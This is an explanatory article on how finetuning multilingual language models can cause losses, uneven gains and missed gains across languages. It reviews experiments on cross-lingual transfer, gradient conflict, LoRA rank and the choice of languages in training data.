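# Unequal effects of finetuning across languages in multilingual language models

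## Finetuning, and three ways languages can fare unequally

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. A multilingual model does so in many languages. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its predictions. Finetuning is further training of the pretrained model on data for a particular task, such as solving maths problems or calling software tools. Most of that data is in English. Finetuning usually raises the average score across languages, but scores may rise a lot in English, rise slightly in Swahili and fall in Yoruba.

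The starting model is the model just before the finetuning under discussion. It may have only been pretrained, or its developer may have trained it further (post-training) to follow instructions or reason at length. Either way, it already has strengths and weaknesses in each language.

### How one model handles many languages

A multilingual model processes text in every language with the same weights. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a test of how much the languages share inside Claude, the company's own model. When researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time, and Claude answered in the language of the question.

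Researchers often describe the process in stages. The model maps the input into a space of concepts common to its languages, works on the concepts there, and maps the result into the output language. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, tested this in a small European model, EuroLLM. They recorded the model's internal activity while it translated the word for "mill" between several pairs of languages, such as Spanish to English, and averaged the recordings. Then they inserted the average while the model was translating "skirt" from Estonian into French. If the model then writes "moulin", French for "mill", the inserted activity must have carried the concept without tying it to the languages it came from. For most language pairs, this worked about as well as ordinary translation, and it worked from early in pretraining. How well a language lined up with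 the common space depended on its share of the training text. EuroLLM largely failed to translate into or out of Swahili and Welsh, which were not in its training data.

Because of this sharing, training on data in one language can change a model's score in another, an effect called cross-lingual transfer. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, use the term for the beneficial case, in which abilities carry over from well-represented languages to under-represented ones. Transfer can also do harm, because finetuning on English alters weights that the model also uses for Yoruba questions. According to research summarised in *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), the shared space leans towards English in models trained mostly on English text, with the intermediate states for a prompt in another language often decoding into English words.

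### Why the text is mostly English

Estimates of how much of the web is in English differ widely. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) gives 49.5% of websites in August 2026. OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, gives about 20% of web pages, just ahead of Chinese at 19%. Part of the difference may be because one counts websites and the other counts pages.

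The share of English in training text is higher than either figure. Few developers publish the language proportions, so Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated them. They had each model generate 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and identified the language of each, assuming that the output resembles the training text. English made up 92.3% of the passages for Llama 3.1, 74.9% for Gemma 3 and 73.4% for Qwen 3, against 43.0% of a sample of Common Crawl, the public web archive from which much training text comes. For Llama 2, whose developer did publish the proportions, the method ranked the languages in roughly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.80). These are estimates, but the gap between 43% and 92% is too large for error in the method to explain much of it. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on the Ling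 2.0 models, directly reports that multilingual data, covering about 30 languages, made up 4% of the pretraining corpus.

This is partly because English web text is abundant, varied and often of good quality. Developers also raise English's share because most applications are in English and they want to protect performance there, as *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) notes.

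A lower-resource language is one with little digital text or little labelled data (such as questions with known answers), however many people speak it. Swahili has some 200 million speakers, according to *Why AI Performance Varies Across Languages*, a post in priankr's personal newsletter, but researchers still class it as lower-resource. *English is Not All You Need* (Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) classes Bengali, Telugu and Thai as lower-resource, and Spanish and Japanese as higher-resource. The dividing line is a convention, and nearly all of the world's more than 7,000 languages fall on the lower side of it. Few of them appear in any test.

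### What finetuning changes

In supervised finetuning (SFT), developers supply questions with example answers, and training makes the model more likely to reproduce those answers. For a question x whose answer consists of the pieces y1, y2, … yn, training pushes down the quantity

−[log p(y1 | x) + log p(y2 | x, y1) + … + log p(yn | x, y1, …, yn−1)]

where p is the probability that the model gives to each piece after everything that precedes it. Only the examples enter this sum. If they are all in English, it can go on falling while the model's Yoruba gets worse.

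Reinforcement learning with checkable answers needs no example answers. The model tries each problem many times, a program checks the final results, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) ran it for 500 steps per training language, with 64 problems per step and eight attempts per problem. Their algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. If two of eight attempts are right and score 1, and the other six score 0, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the right attempts, which are 0.75 above the average, more probable and the wrong ones, which are 0.25 below it, less probable. When all eight fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

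A problem of suitable difficulty in English may be far too hard for the same model in Telugu. If so, a translated English training set will contain many problems that provide no training signal. Dobler and colleagues therefore generated new problems and adjusted the difficulty to the model's performance. A task became harder once more than 70% of the last 32 attempts succeeded, and could become easier again if fewer than 10% did.

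Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own attempts, whereas SFT often trains on answers from elsewhere, and this seems to affect how much the model forgets. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two at similar performance on a new task and found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better. Models tended to forget more when their output probabilities on the new task had moved further from the starting model's. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found more forgetting under SFT. However, both papers compare a target task with other abilities, and forgetting a task is different from getting worse in a language.

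LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of finetuning that needs fewer computing resources than full finetuning, and developers can use it with either SFT or reinforcement learning. Full finetuning may change every weight, whereas LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged. It trains two narrow matrices, B and A, and adds their product to W, so the finetuned model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A each contain 4,096 × 16 numbers, for a total of about 131,000, less than 1% as many as W.

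LoRA can still affect languages outside the training data, even though it leaves the original weights unchanged, because text in those languages, such as Yoruba, also passes through W + BA. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that LoRA and full finetuning produce weight matrices with very different structure. This difference may not matter much for performance on the trained task. Thinking Machines, an AI company, reports that LoRA matches full finetuning in reinforcement learning even at low rank.

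### The gap that was there before

Comparing languages requires a parallel test set, which has the same questions in several languages. MGSM, which is widely used, consists of 250 grade-school maths problems that translators put into ten languages besides English. Errors in some of the translations made gaps between languages hard to estimate, and other researchers later issued a corrected version. MMLU-ProX covers 29 languages with multiple-choice questions that test knowledge and reasoning. Bajpai and colleagues find that recent models carry over nearly all of their English success to the other languages on the corrected MGSM and a shortened MMLU-ProX, and they call for harder tests.

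On the original MGSM, Takase and Honda measured scores of 95.6% in English and 74.4% in Swahili for Qwen3-32B. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 78.8% in English and 53.2% in Japanese, which is not usually considered a lower-resource language. The strongest models have come close to parity on some tests. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Multilingual support*, Claude Fable 5.2's Yoruba score on a translated knowledge test is 98.5% of its English score, compared with 87.0% for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic reported 80.3% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.1 and 52.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but with a different translation of the test, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable.

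These gaps all exist in models as their developers released them. A company that finetunes such a model inherits its gaps and may widen them, narrow them or leave them unchanged. *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Hu, Vulić and Korhonen, 2025) distinguishes intrinsic bias, which lies in the model's internal representations, from adaptation bias, which arises when someone adapts the model to a task. A single test after finetuning measures their combined effect.

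### Loss, uneven gain and missed gain

Let S(L) be the starting model's accuracy in language L, and F(L) its accuracy after a finetune F, on the same parallel test set. Let G be some other finetune that the developer could feasibly have carried out on the same starting model. Then there is

- a loss in L if F(L) − S(L) < 0;
- an uneven gain in L, relative to English, if 0 < F(L) − S(L) < F(English) − S(English);
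- a missed gain in L if G(L) − F(L) > 0.

Identifying a loss means comparing one language's performance before and after finetuning. For an uneven gain, the comparison is with a second language, usually English, and both must have improved. For a missed gain, the comparison is with a second finetune. A missed gain can occur alongside a loss or an uneven gain, or in a language that has gained as much as English.

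The earlier gap, S(English) − S(L), appears in none of the three definitions as a fault of the finetune. It does appear in the gap that users meet afterwards:

F(English) − F(L) = [S(English) − S(L)] + [(F(English) − S(English)) − (F(L) − S(L))]

The first bracket is the inheritance. The second is what the finetuning added, and it is negative when L gains more than English.

In this invented example, a developer tests a starting model and two candidate finetunes, A and B, on the same questions in five languages. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

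| Language | Starting model | Finetune A | Change under A | Finetune B | Change under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80 | 90 | +10 | 84 | +4 |
| Spanish | 76 | 85 | +9 | 80 | +4 |
| Hindi | 62 | 66 | +4 | 66 | +4 |
| Swahili | 48 | 49 | +1 | 54 | +6 |
| Yoruba | 40 | 36 | −4 | 41 | +1 |
| Mean | 61.2 | 65.2 | +4.0 | 65.0 | +3.8 |

A developer who looks only at the mean will choose A, because its mean is 0.2 points higher. But A causes a loss in Yoruba, where the score falls from 40 to 36. It causes an uneven gain in Swahili, which gains one point while English gains ten, widening the gap between them from 32 points to 41. It also causes a missed gain of five points in both Swahili and Yoruba, since B would have brought Swahili to 54 and Yoruba to 41.

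Yoruba ends up 54 points behind English under A. It was 40 points behind before finetuning, and the gap grew by 14 because English rose 10 points and Yoruba fell 4. Hindi shows that a language can fare unequally under one definition but not another. It gains only 4 points under A, compared with 10 for English, but it has missed nothing relative to B, which also takes it to 66.

B also has unequal effects by these definitions. Its gains are again uneven, with Yoruba gaining one point and English four, and English and Spanish finish six and five points lower than they would have under A. The definitions describe what happened to each language but don't determine which finetune is fairer.

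Real experiments show the same pattern, sometimes on a larger scale. Dobler and colleagues trained nine starting models on generated reasoning puzzles in one language at a time, then tested them on new puzzles of the same kinds. On average, training in English raised the English score by 25.9 points and the Swahili score by 17.3, an uneven gain with no loss in either language. Training in Swahili raised the Swahili score by 32.2 points, so Swahili's missed gain from training in English was 14.9 points.

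The size of a missed gain depends on which alternative finetunes count as feasible. A developer who can release only one model for everybody may not consider a Swahili-only finetune a real option. Dobler and colleagues also trained on eleven languages together, which raised Swahili by 20.7 points, and compared with that alternative the missed gain shrinks to 3.4 points. An alternative finetune can also use the same data. *ATLAS* (2025) reports that when developers train a multilingual model further on one language, its prediction error in another may fall at first and rise later. Stopping sooner can therefore be the better finetune for that second language.

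Hu and colleagues offer a point of comparison that requires no second finetune. Their "performance potential" is the score an average model would reach in a given language on a given task, estimated statistically from the published results of many models. Comparing a model's score with this estimate can show that it does badly in Haitian Creole relative to other models. However, the comparison cannot show that a different finetune would have done better, because the other models started from different weights and this model might not be able to match them however it is finetuned.

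### Compared with what?

Whether a finetuned model's score counts as a gain or a shortfall depends on the baseline. Dhaliwal and colleagues ran 220 supervised finetunes on maths and on software-tool calls. Finetuning in almost any language improved scores in all the languages compared with the pretrained model, so an English-only finetune looks harmless by that measure. But English-only finetunes usually scored lower in a second language than finetunes on English plus that language, with a median difference of 8.4 points in maths and 9.27 in tool calls. Comparing only with the pretrained model would hide this missed gain.

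Comparison with a second finetune can also show that mixing languages caused little of a loss. In *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026), the correctness of a Qwen3 model's English answers fell from 86.2% at release to 74.1% after SFT on several languages. SFT on English alone lowered it to 74.5%, so the other languages could account for less than half a point of the loss of about twelve points.

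*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) uses "accuracy loss" to mean how far other languages fall short of English on the same questions. For Gemma 4, that shortfall averages between 2.6 and 3.5 points with or without finetuning. It would be alarming if read as a loss from finetuning, but almost all of it was there beforehand.

The gap to English can widen even when transfer improves. Bajpai and colleagues compared a small and a large Gemma 3 model on MMLU-ProX and found an average gap of 2.7 points in the small one and 6.4 in the large one. Yet the large model scored higher on their measure of transfer, 77.2 against 58.4, which estimates how much of a model's English success carries over to other languages. The small model had little English success to carry over. Similarly, if a language always reaches 80% of the English score, the gap is 10 points when English is at 50 and 18 when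 it is at 90. For this reason, it helps to check an uneven gain as a ratio too. In the invented example, Swahili falls from 60% of the English score to 54% under finetune A, so it fell further behind English by both measures.

Finetuning can appear to help or harm a language depending on how the models are tested, so the test has to be the same before and after. Takase and Honda tested ABEJA-Qwen2.5-32b-Japanese, which its developer made by training a Qwen model further on Japanese text and then on instructions. They gave this model and the original Qwen model six worked examples before every maths problem. When the reasoning in the examples was in Japanese, accuracy on Japanese problems was 76.0% for the original model and 32.8% for the Japanese version. When the reasoning was in English, accuracy was 71.2% for the original model and 83.2% for the Japanese version.

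Scores may also be off-task, meaning that they measure a task other than the one the developer finetuned for. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) separates three cases: the same task in another language, another task in the same language, and another task in another language. Finetuning on maths may well raise a model's Swahili maths score and lower its Swahili reading comprehension score, in which case the overall effect on Swahili can't be described as simply positive or negative.

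Finally, small changes may be noise. *Donors and Recipients* counts any rise in score as positive transfer, but counts a fall as harm only if it is at least one point. Whether a one-point change is meaningful depends on the size of the test. MGSM has 250 questions, so one question is worth 0.4 points, and a score near 40% has a margin of error of about six points either way, though comparing two models question by question can narrow it. *PolyRoute* (2026), which tests how well models route requests in twelve languages, has about 27 questions per language, so one question is worth 3.7 points. On a test of that size, the four-point fall in Yoruba would amount to about one question.

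## What finetuning in one language does to the others

*Donors and Recipients* separately measures how finetuning affects other languages and other tasks. The researchers finetuned a model on one task in one language at a time, then tested it on everything else. They published the first results in November 2025 and later changed the experiment substantially. The results differ between versions on whether finetuning harms performance on other tasks.

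For the first version, the researchers used seven instruction-tuned models, three from the Llama 3 family and four from Qwen 2.5, with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights. The tasks covered common sense, knowledge, factuality, maths, coding and social bias. They finetuned each model with LoRA on one task in one language, such as science questions in French. Then they tested the finetuned model on every other combination of task and language and subtracted the original model's score from each result.

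| Tested on | Mean change (points) | Median change | Share that rose | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, other languages | +1.63 | +0.79 | 67% | 11% |
| Other tasks, same language | −1.57 | −0.04 | 39% | 31% |
| Other tasks, other languages | −1.23 | −0.09 | 35% | 28% |

The harm rate is the share of results that fell by more than one point after finetuning. On tasks the model wasn't finetuned on, the typical change was close to zero, but a minority of large drops pulled the mean down. These drops were about as common in the finetuning language as in other languages, so changing the task was riskier than changing the language.

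The gain of 1.63 points is an average over tasks with very different results. Finetuning on social bias in one language raised scores on the same test in other languages by 10.5 points, and finetuning on factuality raised them by 4.16. For common sense and knowledge the gain was below one point. Finetuning on maths lowered maths scores in other languages by 3.21 points, whereas it raised them in the experiments by Dhaliwal and colleagues, which started from models that had only been pretrained. The models here had already been through their developers' post-training, so they may have had less room to improve and more existing skill that finetuning could damage.

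### The off-task losses disappeared in the revision

Since its January 2026 revision, *Donors and Recipients* has reported a net gain on other tasks as well. It now covers nine models, including some from Google's Gemma family, and uses the same eleven languages on four tests: ARC-Challenge (science questions), Global-MMLU-Lite (knowledge of many subjects), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene), and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). On the task used for finetuning, scores in other languages rose by 1.25 points on average, with a harm rate of 7.1%. On other tasks, scores rose by 0.81 points in the finetuning language and 0.78 in other languages, with harm rates of 11.4% and 9.5%.

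The cause of the reversal is uncertain because the tests and the training both changed. The current version has no maths test, and in the first version nearly every kind of finetuning lowered maths scores. The first version also trained models to reproduce the question as well as the answer, whereas on three of the four current tests they learn only the answer. Either change could have removed much of the damage. The first version's off-task losses came from one training recipe and one set of tests, so they don't show that finetuning in a single language usually harms other abilities.

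The new gains also come mostly from one test in each setting. Finetuning on another test in the same language raised Global-MMLU-Lite by 2.78 points but changed the other three tests by between −0.10 and +0.52. When models were tested on the finetuning task in other languages, TruthfulQA rose by 3.91 points, while the other three tests rose by about 0.36 on average. Global-MMLU-Lite rose by 0.69 points on average in this setting, but 21.5% of its results fell by a point or more.

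### Donor and recipient scores

To find out which languages help others and which benefit, the researchers gave each language two scores. A donor score measures how much training in that language helps the rest. A recipient score measures how much the language gains when the training is in some other language. The calculation has three steps:

1. Finetune a model on a test in language A, measure its score on the same test in language B, and subtract the starting model's score in B.
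2. Average this change over all tests and models to get a single number, Δ(A→B), for each ordered pair of languages.
3. Average Δ(A→B) over every B other than A to get A's donor score, and over every A other than B to get B's recipient score.

After training in English, for example, the average change was 0.91 points in Bengali, 1.15 in Arabic, 1.78 in Chinese and 2.41 in Spanish. The mean over all ten other languages is 1.53, which is English's donor score. Bengali gained 0.91 points from English, 0.67 from Hindi and 0.28 from Italian, and its mean over all ten sources, 0.60, is its recipient score. These are the scores in the current version, with the harm rate for each language as a recipient:

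| Language | Donor score | Recipient score | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.53 | 1.30 | 4.7% |
| Portuguese | 1.50 | 1.21 | 7.2% |
| French | 1.47 | 1.05 | 11.1% |
| Indonesian | 1.33 | 1.11 | 9.2% |
| German | 1.27 | 1.46 | 7.2% |
| Chinese | 1.25 | 1.19 | 8.3% |
| Italian | 1.24 | 1.69 | 3.6% |
| Spanish | 1.18 | 2.13 | 8.9% |
| Arabic | 0.99 | 1.14 | 4.7% |
| Hindi | 0.98 | 0.84 | 10.3% |
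| Bengali | 0.97 | 0.60 | 3.1% |

All the scores are positive, so on average every language helped and every language benefited. Bengali and Hindi gained least, and uneven gains like this leave lower-resource languages further behind. However, a small average gain did not mean a high risk of loss, since finetuning harmed Bengali least often and French, which has far more text, most often.

The first version covered many more languages, and its results differed. Turkish was the strongest donor, followed by Dutch and Ukrainian. Japanese, Korean, Swahili, Thai and Yoruba had negative scores in both roles. Swahili and Yoruba are lower-resource languages, but Japanese and Korean have plenty of digital text, so a shortage of data can't fully explain the negative scores.

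Part of the explanation may be that the tests did not all cover the same languages. The social-bias test, which had by far the largest gains, exists only in English, Dutch, Spanish and Turkish, and this would favour Turkish and Dutch. Japanese, Swahili and Thai are in the maths test, where training in one language lowered scores in the others. None of the five languages with negative scores is in the standard translation of the factuality test, where the gains were also large. A language's score in the first version thus depended partly on which tests included it. The current version removes this problem, but it leaves out all five of those languages, as well as Turkish, Dutch and Ukrainian, so it cannot be used to check whether their roles were real.

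### Why Turkish and Swedish seem to change roles

The first version also contains a matrix of training languages (rows) against tested languages (columns) that seems to contradict the donor scores. Turkish has the best donor score, but in the matrix, training in Turkish has mixed and often negative effects on other languages. Training in Swedish does substantial harm in the matrix, even though Swedish has a positive donor score.

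A donor score counts only results on the task the model was trained on, tested in other languages. Each matrix entry averages the effect of training in one language on scores in another across tasks, and the matrix's description does not restrict this average to the trained task. The matrix therefore appears to include results on other tasks, which were more numerous and negative on average.

Suppose that training in some language raises other languages' scores by 3 points on the trained task and lowers them by 1.2 points on each of five other tasks. The donor score, which covers only the trained task, is +3. The matrix average, which covers all six tasks, is (3 − 5 × 1.2) / 6 = −0.5. The donor score is the relevant figure for someone who needs a model for a single task in many languages, while the matrix average is relevant if the model's other abilities also need to be kept.

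The current version supports this explanation. Its matrix covers only the trained task, and each row's average equals that language's donor score.

### Starting scores and disagreement between models

If languages with high scores gain more from finetuning, it will widen gaps that already exist. The researchers tested this in the first version by fitting a straight line to the results. Let x be the starting model's score as a fraction between 0 and 1. For the same task in other languages, the line was

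change in points = 0.08 + 4.81x

A score that started at 30% would thus rise by about 1.5 points, and one that started at 70% by about 3.4. Higher starting scores clearly tend to go with larger gains, but the line accounts for only 2.3% of the variation, so a starting score is almost useless for predicting a particular case. The line also pools every test and model, so a high x may reflect a well-supported language, an easy test or a large model.

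On other tasks the slope was negative (−8.15 in the same language and −6.13 in others), and scores that started above roughly 15% tended to fall. The slope may be negative partly because a very low score has little room to fall. The fitted lines explained between 4% and 5% of the variation.

A weak model may gain more from finetuning than a strong one, even if the stronger languages within each model gain more than the weaker ones. Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, finetuned seven models on Arabic and tested their reading comprehension in several languages. Models with low starting scores improved greatly in all of the languages, while those with high starting scores barely improved.

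The languages that benefit most also differ from model to model. *Donors and Recipients* measures this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the languages rank in the same order in two models, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. In the paper's first version, the median for the same task was 0.24, meaning that the same one of two languages gained more in both models about 62% of the time. In the current version, the median is 0.03, which corresponds to just under 52%, compared with 50% by chance.

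The paper nevertheless concludes that broad tiers are consistent across models, with Romance languages gaining more than Indic ones. That is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.03. If Bengali and Hindi had gained less than the other eight recipients in every model, with the order otherwise random, the correlation would have been about 0.36. The tiers describe averages over many runs, so a developer with one model and one dataset can't rely on them.

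The evidence is better that languages differ in how much they respond to finetuning overall. In the current version, 75.4% of the variation in same-task results depended on the target (the test and language in which the model was evaluated), 8.8% on the training data and 4.2% on the model. Much of the target's share must come from differences between tests, since scores rose much more on TruthfulQA than on the others. But on Global-MMLU-Lite alone, where only the tested language varies, the target still accounts for 52.3%.

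### Shared weights and conflicting updates

The usual explanation for these effects starts from the fact that all languages use the same weights. For each batch of training examples, the training program computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives the direction and rate at which the model's prediction error would change if that weight increased. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Let gᵢ be the gradient for the training language, gⱼ the gradient for some other language and η the size of the step. The error in the other language then changes by approximately

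ΔEⱼ ≈ −η (gⱼ · gᵢ)

where the dot means multiplying the two numbers for each weight and adding up the products. A positive sum means that the step also reduces the error in the other language. A negative sum means that the two gradients conflict and the error there increases.

Suppose an invented model has two weights, a step size of 0.01 and gradients of (3, 1) for English, (2, 2) for Spanish and (−2, 1) for Yoruba. A step on English data lowers the English error by 0.01 × (3×3 + 1×1) = 0.10 and the Spanish error by 0.01 × (2×3 + 2×1) = 0.08. For Yoruba the sum is −2×3 + 1×1 = −5, so the error rises by 0.05.

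An experiment on pretraining is evidence that sharing weights causes both the help and the harm. Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov (2020), in *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models*, pretrained small models on one language, either alone or together with English, and then finetuned and tested each model in that language. On a test of recognising names in text, adding English lowered the Telugu score from 82.1 to 76.2 and raised the Swahili score from 85.1 to 86.1. Researchers had mostly reported such interference in higher-resource languages, but the Telugu result showed that it can also hurt lower-resource ones.

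Wang and colleagues then gave each language its own copy of some layers. This removed most of the interference between languages, and Telugu's score recovered to 81.2. But it also removed most of the transfer. When they finetuned a model in one language and tested it in another, the average score on the same test fell from 57.4 to 13.8.

Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, measured conflict between languages directly by tracking the gradients of eight languages while finetuning on all of them. In Llama 3 8B, the gradients of different languages often conflicted throughout training. In Qwen3 8B, which started with stronger multilingual abilities, they mostly agreed, with occasional sharp conflicts. The conflicts were concentrated in particular layers, often the earliest or the last. This fits the account that a model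 converts each language into shared concepts and back again, since languages should then differ most in those layers.

They also tested what happens when training removes the conflicts. One of their three methods subtracts from each gradient the part that opposes another language's gradient:

gᵢ ← gᵢ − [(gᵢ · gⱼ) / (gⱼ · gⱼ)] gⱼ

In the invented example, gᵢ · gⱼ is −5 and gⱼ · gⱼ is 5, so the English gradient changes from (3, 1) to (1, 2). A step along the new gradient leaves the Yoruba error unchanged and lowers the English error by 0.05 instead of 0.10. Across four real models, the three methods scored between 1.6 and 2.9 points higher than ordinary finetuning on the eight training languages. Part of that gain came from balancing the languages in each batch, but the methods still scored 0.8 to 1.8 points higher than balanced training.

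Hoang and colleagues intervened on the conflicts, so their result is stronger evidence than a correlation would be, but it is not conclusive. Scores also rose in five languages that were not in the training data, whose gradients the methods never compared, so the methods may help partly by making training gentler in general. Fewer conflicts also do not guarantee a better model. *Data-Efficient Cross-Lingual Transfer with Language-Specific Subnetworks* (2022) compared two ways of training a model on several languages and found that the one with 13% more conflicts had the better average score. However, when each language could update only part of the network, conflicts fell and scores improved.

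If changes to shared weights are responsible, larger changes should bring both more help and more harm. An additional experiment in *Donors and Recipients* supports this. The researchers varied the rank of LoRA, which sets how many numbers it trains, for three models, two tasks and three training languages. These are the results for the trained task in other languages:

| LoRA rank | Mean change (points) | Harm rate |
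|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.85 | 5.0% |
| 16 | +0.94 | 5.6% |
| 32 | +1.23 | 8.3% |
| 64 | +1.53 | 16.1% |
| 128 | +2.17 | 19.4% |

Raising the LoRA rank from 8 to 128 multiplied the average gain by about two and a half and the harm rate by almost four. A developer who chose the rank by average gain alone would pick the one that harms other languages most often. Full finetuning gave almost the same average gain as LoRA at rank 32, but individual results moved in the same direction under both methods only about 67% of the time.

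The shared-weights explanation also suggests that related languages should help one another, because they would use similar weights in similar ways. The evidence for this is mixed. In *Donors and Recipients*, language pairs with more similar syntax tended to show larger gains (the rank correlation between syntactic distance and gain was −0.61). But four of the eleven languages are Romance languages, which are both similar and well resourced, so the effects of similarity and resources are hard to separate. Bengali gained less from Hindi, its closest relative in the set, than from English or Chinese. Haj Ahmed and colleagues found that training on Arabic gave other Semitic languages no advantage over unrelated ones.

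*Interference Matrix* (2025) covers far more languages (83), but in encoder models, which analyse text rather than generate it. Interference between two languages was more closely related to their writing systems than to their language families, and it was often stronger in one direction than in the other. Lower-resource languages were more likely both to suffer interference and to cause it. The writing system may matter because languages with the same script share many word pieces. However, in the first version of *Donors and Recipients*, Japanese and Thai, which have their own scripts, did as badly as Swahili and Yoruba, which use the Latin alphabet.

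Another possibility is that the model's internal activity is weaker in some languages even before finetuning. In *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*, Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025) studied one small model, Gemma 2 2B, using sparse autoencoders, which break internal activity down into interpretable features. For the same phrases, activity was up to 26% lower in medium- and lower-resource languages than in higher-resource ones. Finetuning to close this gap raised activity in Malayalam by 88%, but accuracy on Malayalam science questions rose by only 1.44 points. Weak activity may therefore explain little of the poor performance in these languages.

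Some of the gains may have little to do with language. A model can score badly because it does not answer in the required format, and a few hundred examples in any language can teach it to do so. Haj Ahmed and colleagues favour this explanation because the models that gained most from Arabic finetuning gained just as much from reasoning before answering, without any finetuning. It would also explain why, in the LoRA experiment at rank 32, scores on the trained task improved less in the training language (0.89 points) than in the others (1.23 points). If the models had mainly been learning the task through a particular language, that language should have gained the most. The comparison is rough, though, because the only training languages were Bengali, English and French.

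## Which languages the finetuning data should contain

A developer with English training data can finetune on it alone, replace part of it with data in other languages, or keep all of it and add translations. Replacing part of it both adds another language and reduces the amount of English. If a developer replaces half of 10,000 English examples with Swahili ones and English scores fall, Swahili may have interfered with English, or the model may have needed the other 5,000 English examples. Large replacements sometimes lowered English scores in earlier experiments, but Dhaliwal and colleagues point out that those experiments could not separate the two causes.

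Their own experiments add data for each new language instead of replacing existing data. Each language in a training mixture contributes its own translated version of the same examples, either 10,000 maths problems with worked solutions or about 3,000 dialogues in which the model must call a software tool. A model trained on English and Swahili gets all the English data that an English-only model gets, plus the same content in Swahili, so a lack of English data can't explain a drop in its English score.

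The experiments used five models (Qwen-3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and Gemma-3 with 1 and 4 billion), trained on 22 mixtures of up to ten languages for each task. The test languages were English, Spanish, Japanese, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. Telugu was not in any training mixture.

### Adding one language to English

The simplest comparison is between English alone and English plus Spanish, Japanese, Bengali or Swahili:

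| Tested language | Comparisons in which two languages beat English alone | Median gain in maths (points) | Median gain in tool calls (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The added language | 87.5% (35 of 40) | 8.4 | 9.27 |
| Other non-English languages | 74.4% (119 of 160) | 1.6 | 3.38 |
| English | 75.0% (30 of 40) | 3.4 | 0.88 |

Training only on English therefore usually meant missing a gain, even in English. But the gains outside the added language are small. In maths, 1.6 points is four questions out of 250, and in tool calls, 0.88 points is three or four out of 399. Any higher score counts as a win in the table, however small the difference.

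The comparisons also share baselines. Each of the ten English-only models (five starting models on two tasks) is compared with four bilingual ones. If one English-only run happened to go badly, several bilingual models would beat it, so the published 95% interval for English, 60% to 86%, is probably too narrow.

As the number of languages grew further, scores in lower-resource languages mostly kept rising, while those in higher-resource languages levelled off. The one clear exception was the smallest model, Qwen-3 0.6B, on tool calls. Its scores peaked with four languages in the mixture when tested in higher-resource languages, and with five when tested in lower-resource ones, then declined slightly. Its maths scores showed no such decline.

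A varied mixture can partly make up for leaving a language out. Dhaliwal and colleagues compared finetuning on English plus the tested language (direct training) with finetuning on larger mixtures that excluded the tested language. With six or nine other languages, Spanish and Japanese never did significantly worse than with direct training. For the lower-resource languages, even nine other languages never beat direct training and matched it (no statistically significant difference) in only 62.5% of cases.

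A regression over all the results gives rough estimates of both effects. Including the tested language in the training data added 8.9 points of accuracy. The number of training languages, L, contributed 0.053 × √(L/10), with accuracy as a fraction of 1, so going from one language to ten added 0.053 × (1 − √0.1) ≈ 0.036, or 3.6 points, and going from one to two added about 0.7. For a developer who cares about Swahili, getting Swahili data would therefore probably help more than adding several other languages.

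### Why some single-language runs did harm

These results look much better than those of some experiments with LoRA on one language. Sant, Luque and Escolano (2026), in *Optimizing Multilingual LLMs via Federated Learning*, finetuned Salamandra 2B Instruct, a small European model, on about 49,000 general instructions in one of eight languages or in all eight. These are some of their scores on ROUGE-L, which measures how far the wording of an answer overlaps with a reference answer, from 0 to 1:

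| Finetuned on | English | Spanish | Catalan | Serbian | Croatian | Basque | Mean of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 0.307 | 0.215 | 0.207 | 0.074 | 0.126 | 0.080 | 0.167 |
| English | 0.351 | 0.232 | 0.233 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.105 | 0.197 |
| Catalan | 0.296 | 0.131 | 0.253 | 0.145 | 0.104 | 0.065 | 0.163 |
| Serbian | 0.259 | 0.184 | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.024 | 0.046 | 0.144 |
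| All eight | 0.353 | 0.258 | 0.260 | 0.203 | 0.217 | 0.147 | 0.237 |

Training on English improved every language's scores, but training on Catalan sharply lowered Spanish scores and training on Serbian lowered those of every other language in the table. Croatian's wording score fell almost to zero after Serbian training, but this may be partly an artefact of the alphabet. Serbian often uses Cyrillic and Croatian uses the Latin alphabet, so a model that began answering Croatian questions in Cyrillic would score almost nothing for wording. On a second measure, which compares meaning rather than wording, Croatian rose from 0.856 to 0.869. The losses in English, Spanish and Basque appear on both measures, so they are less likely to be artefacts.

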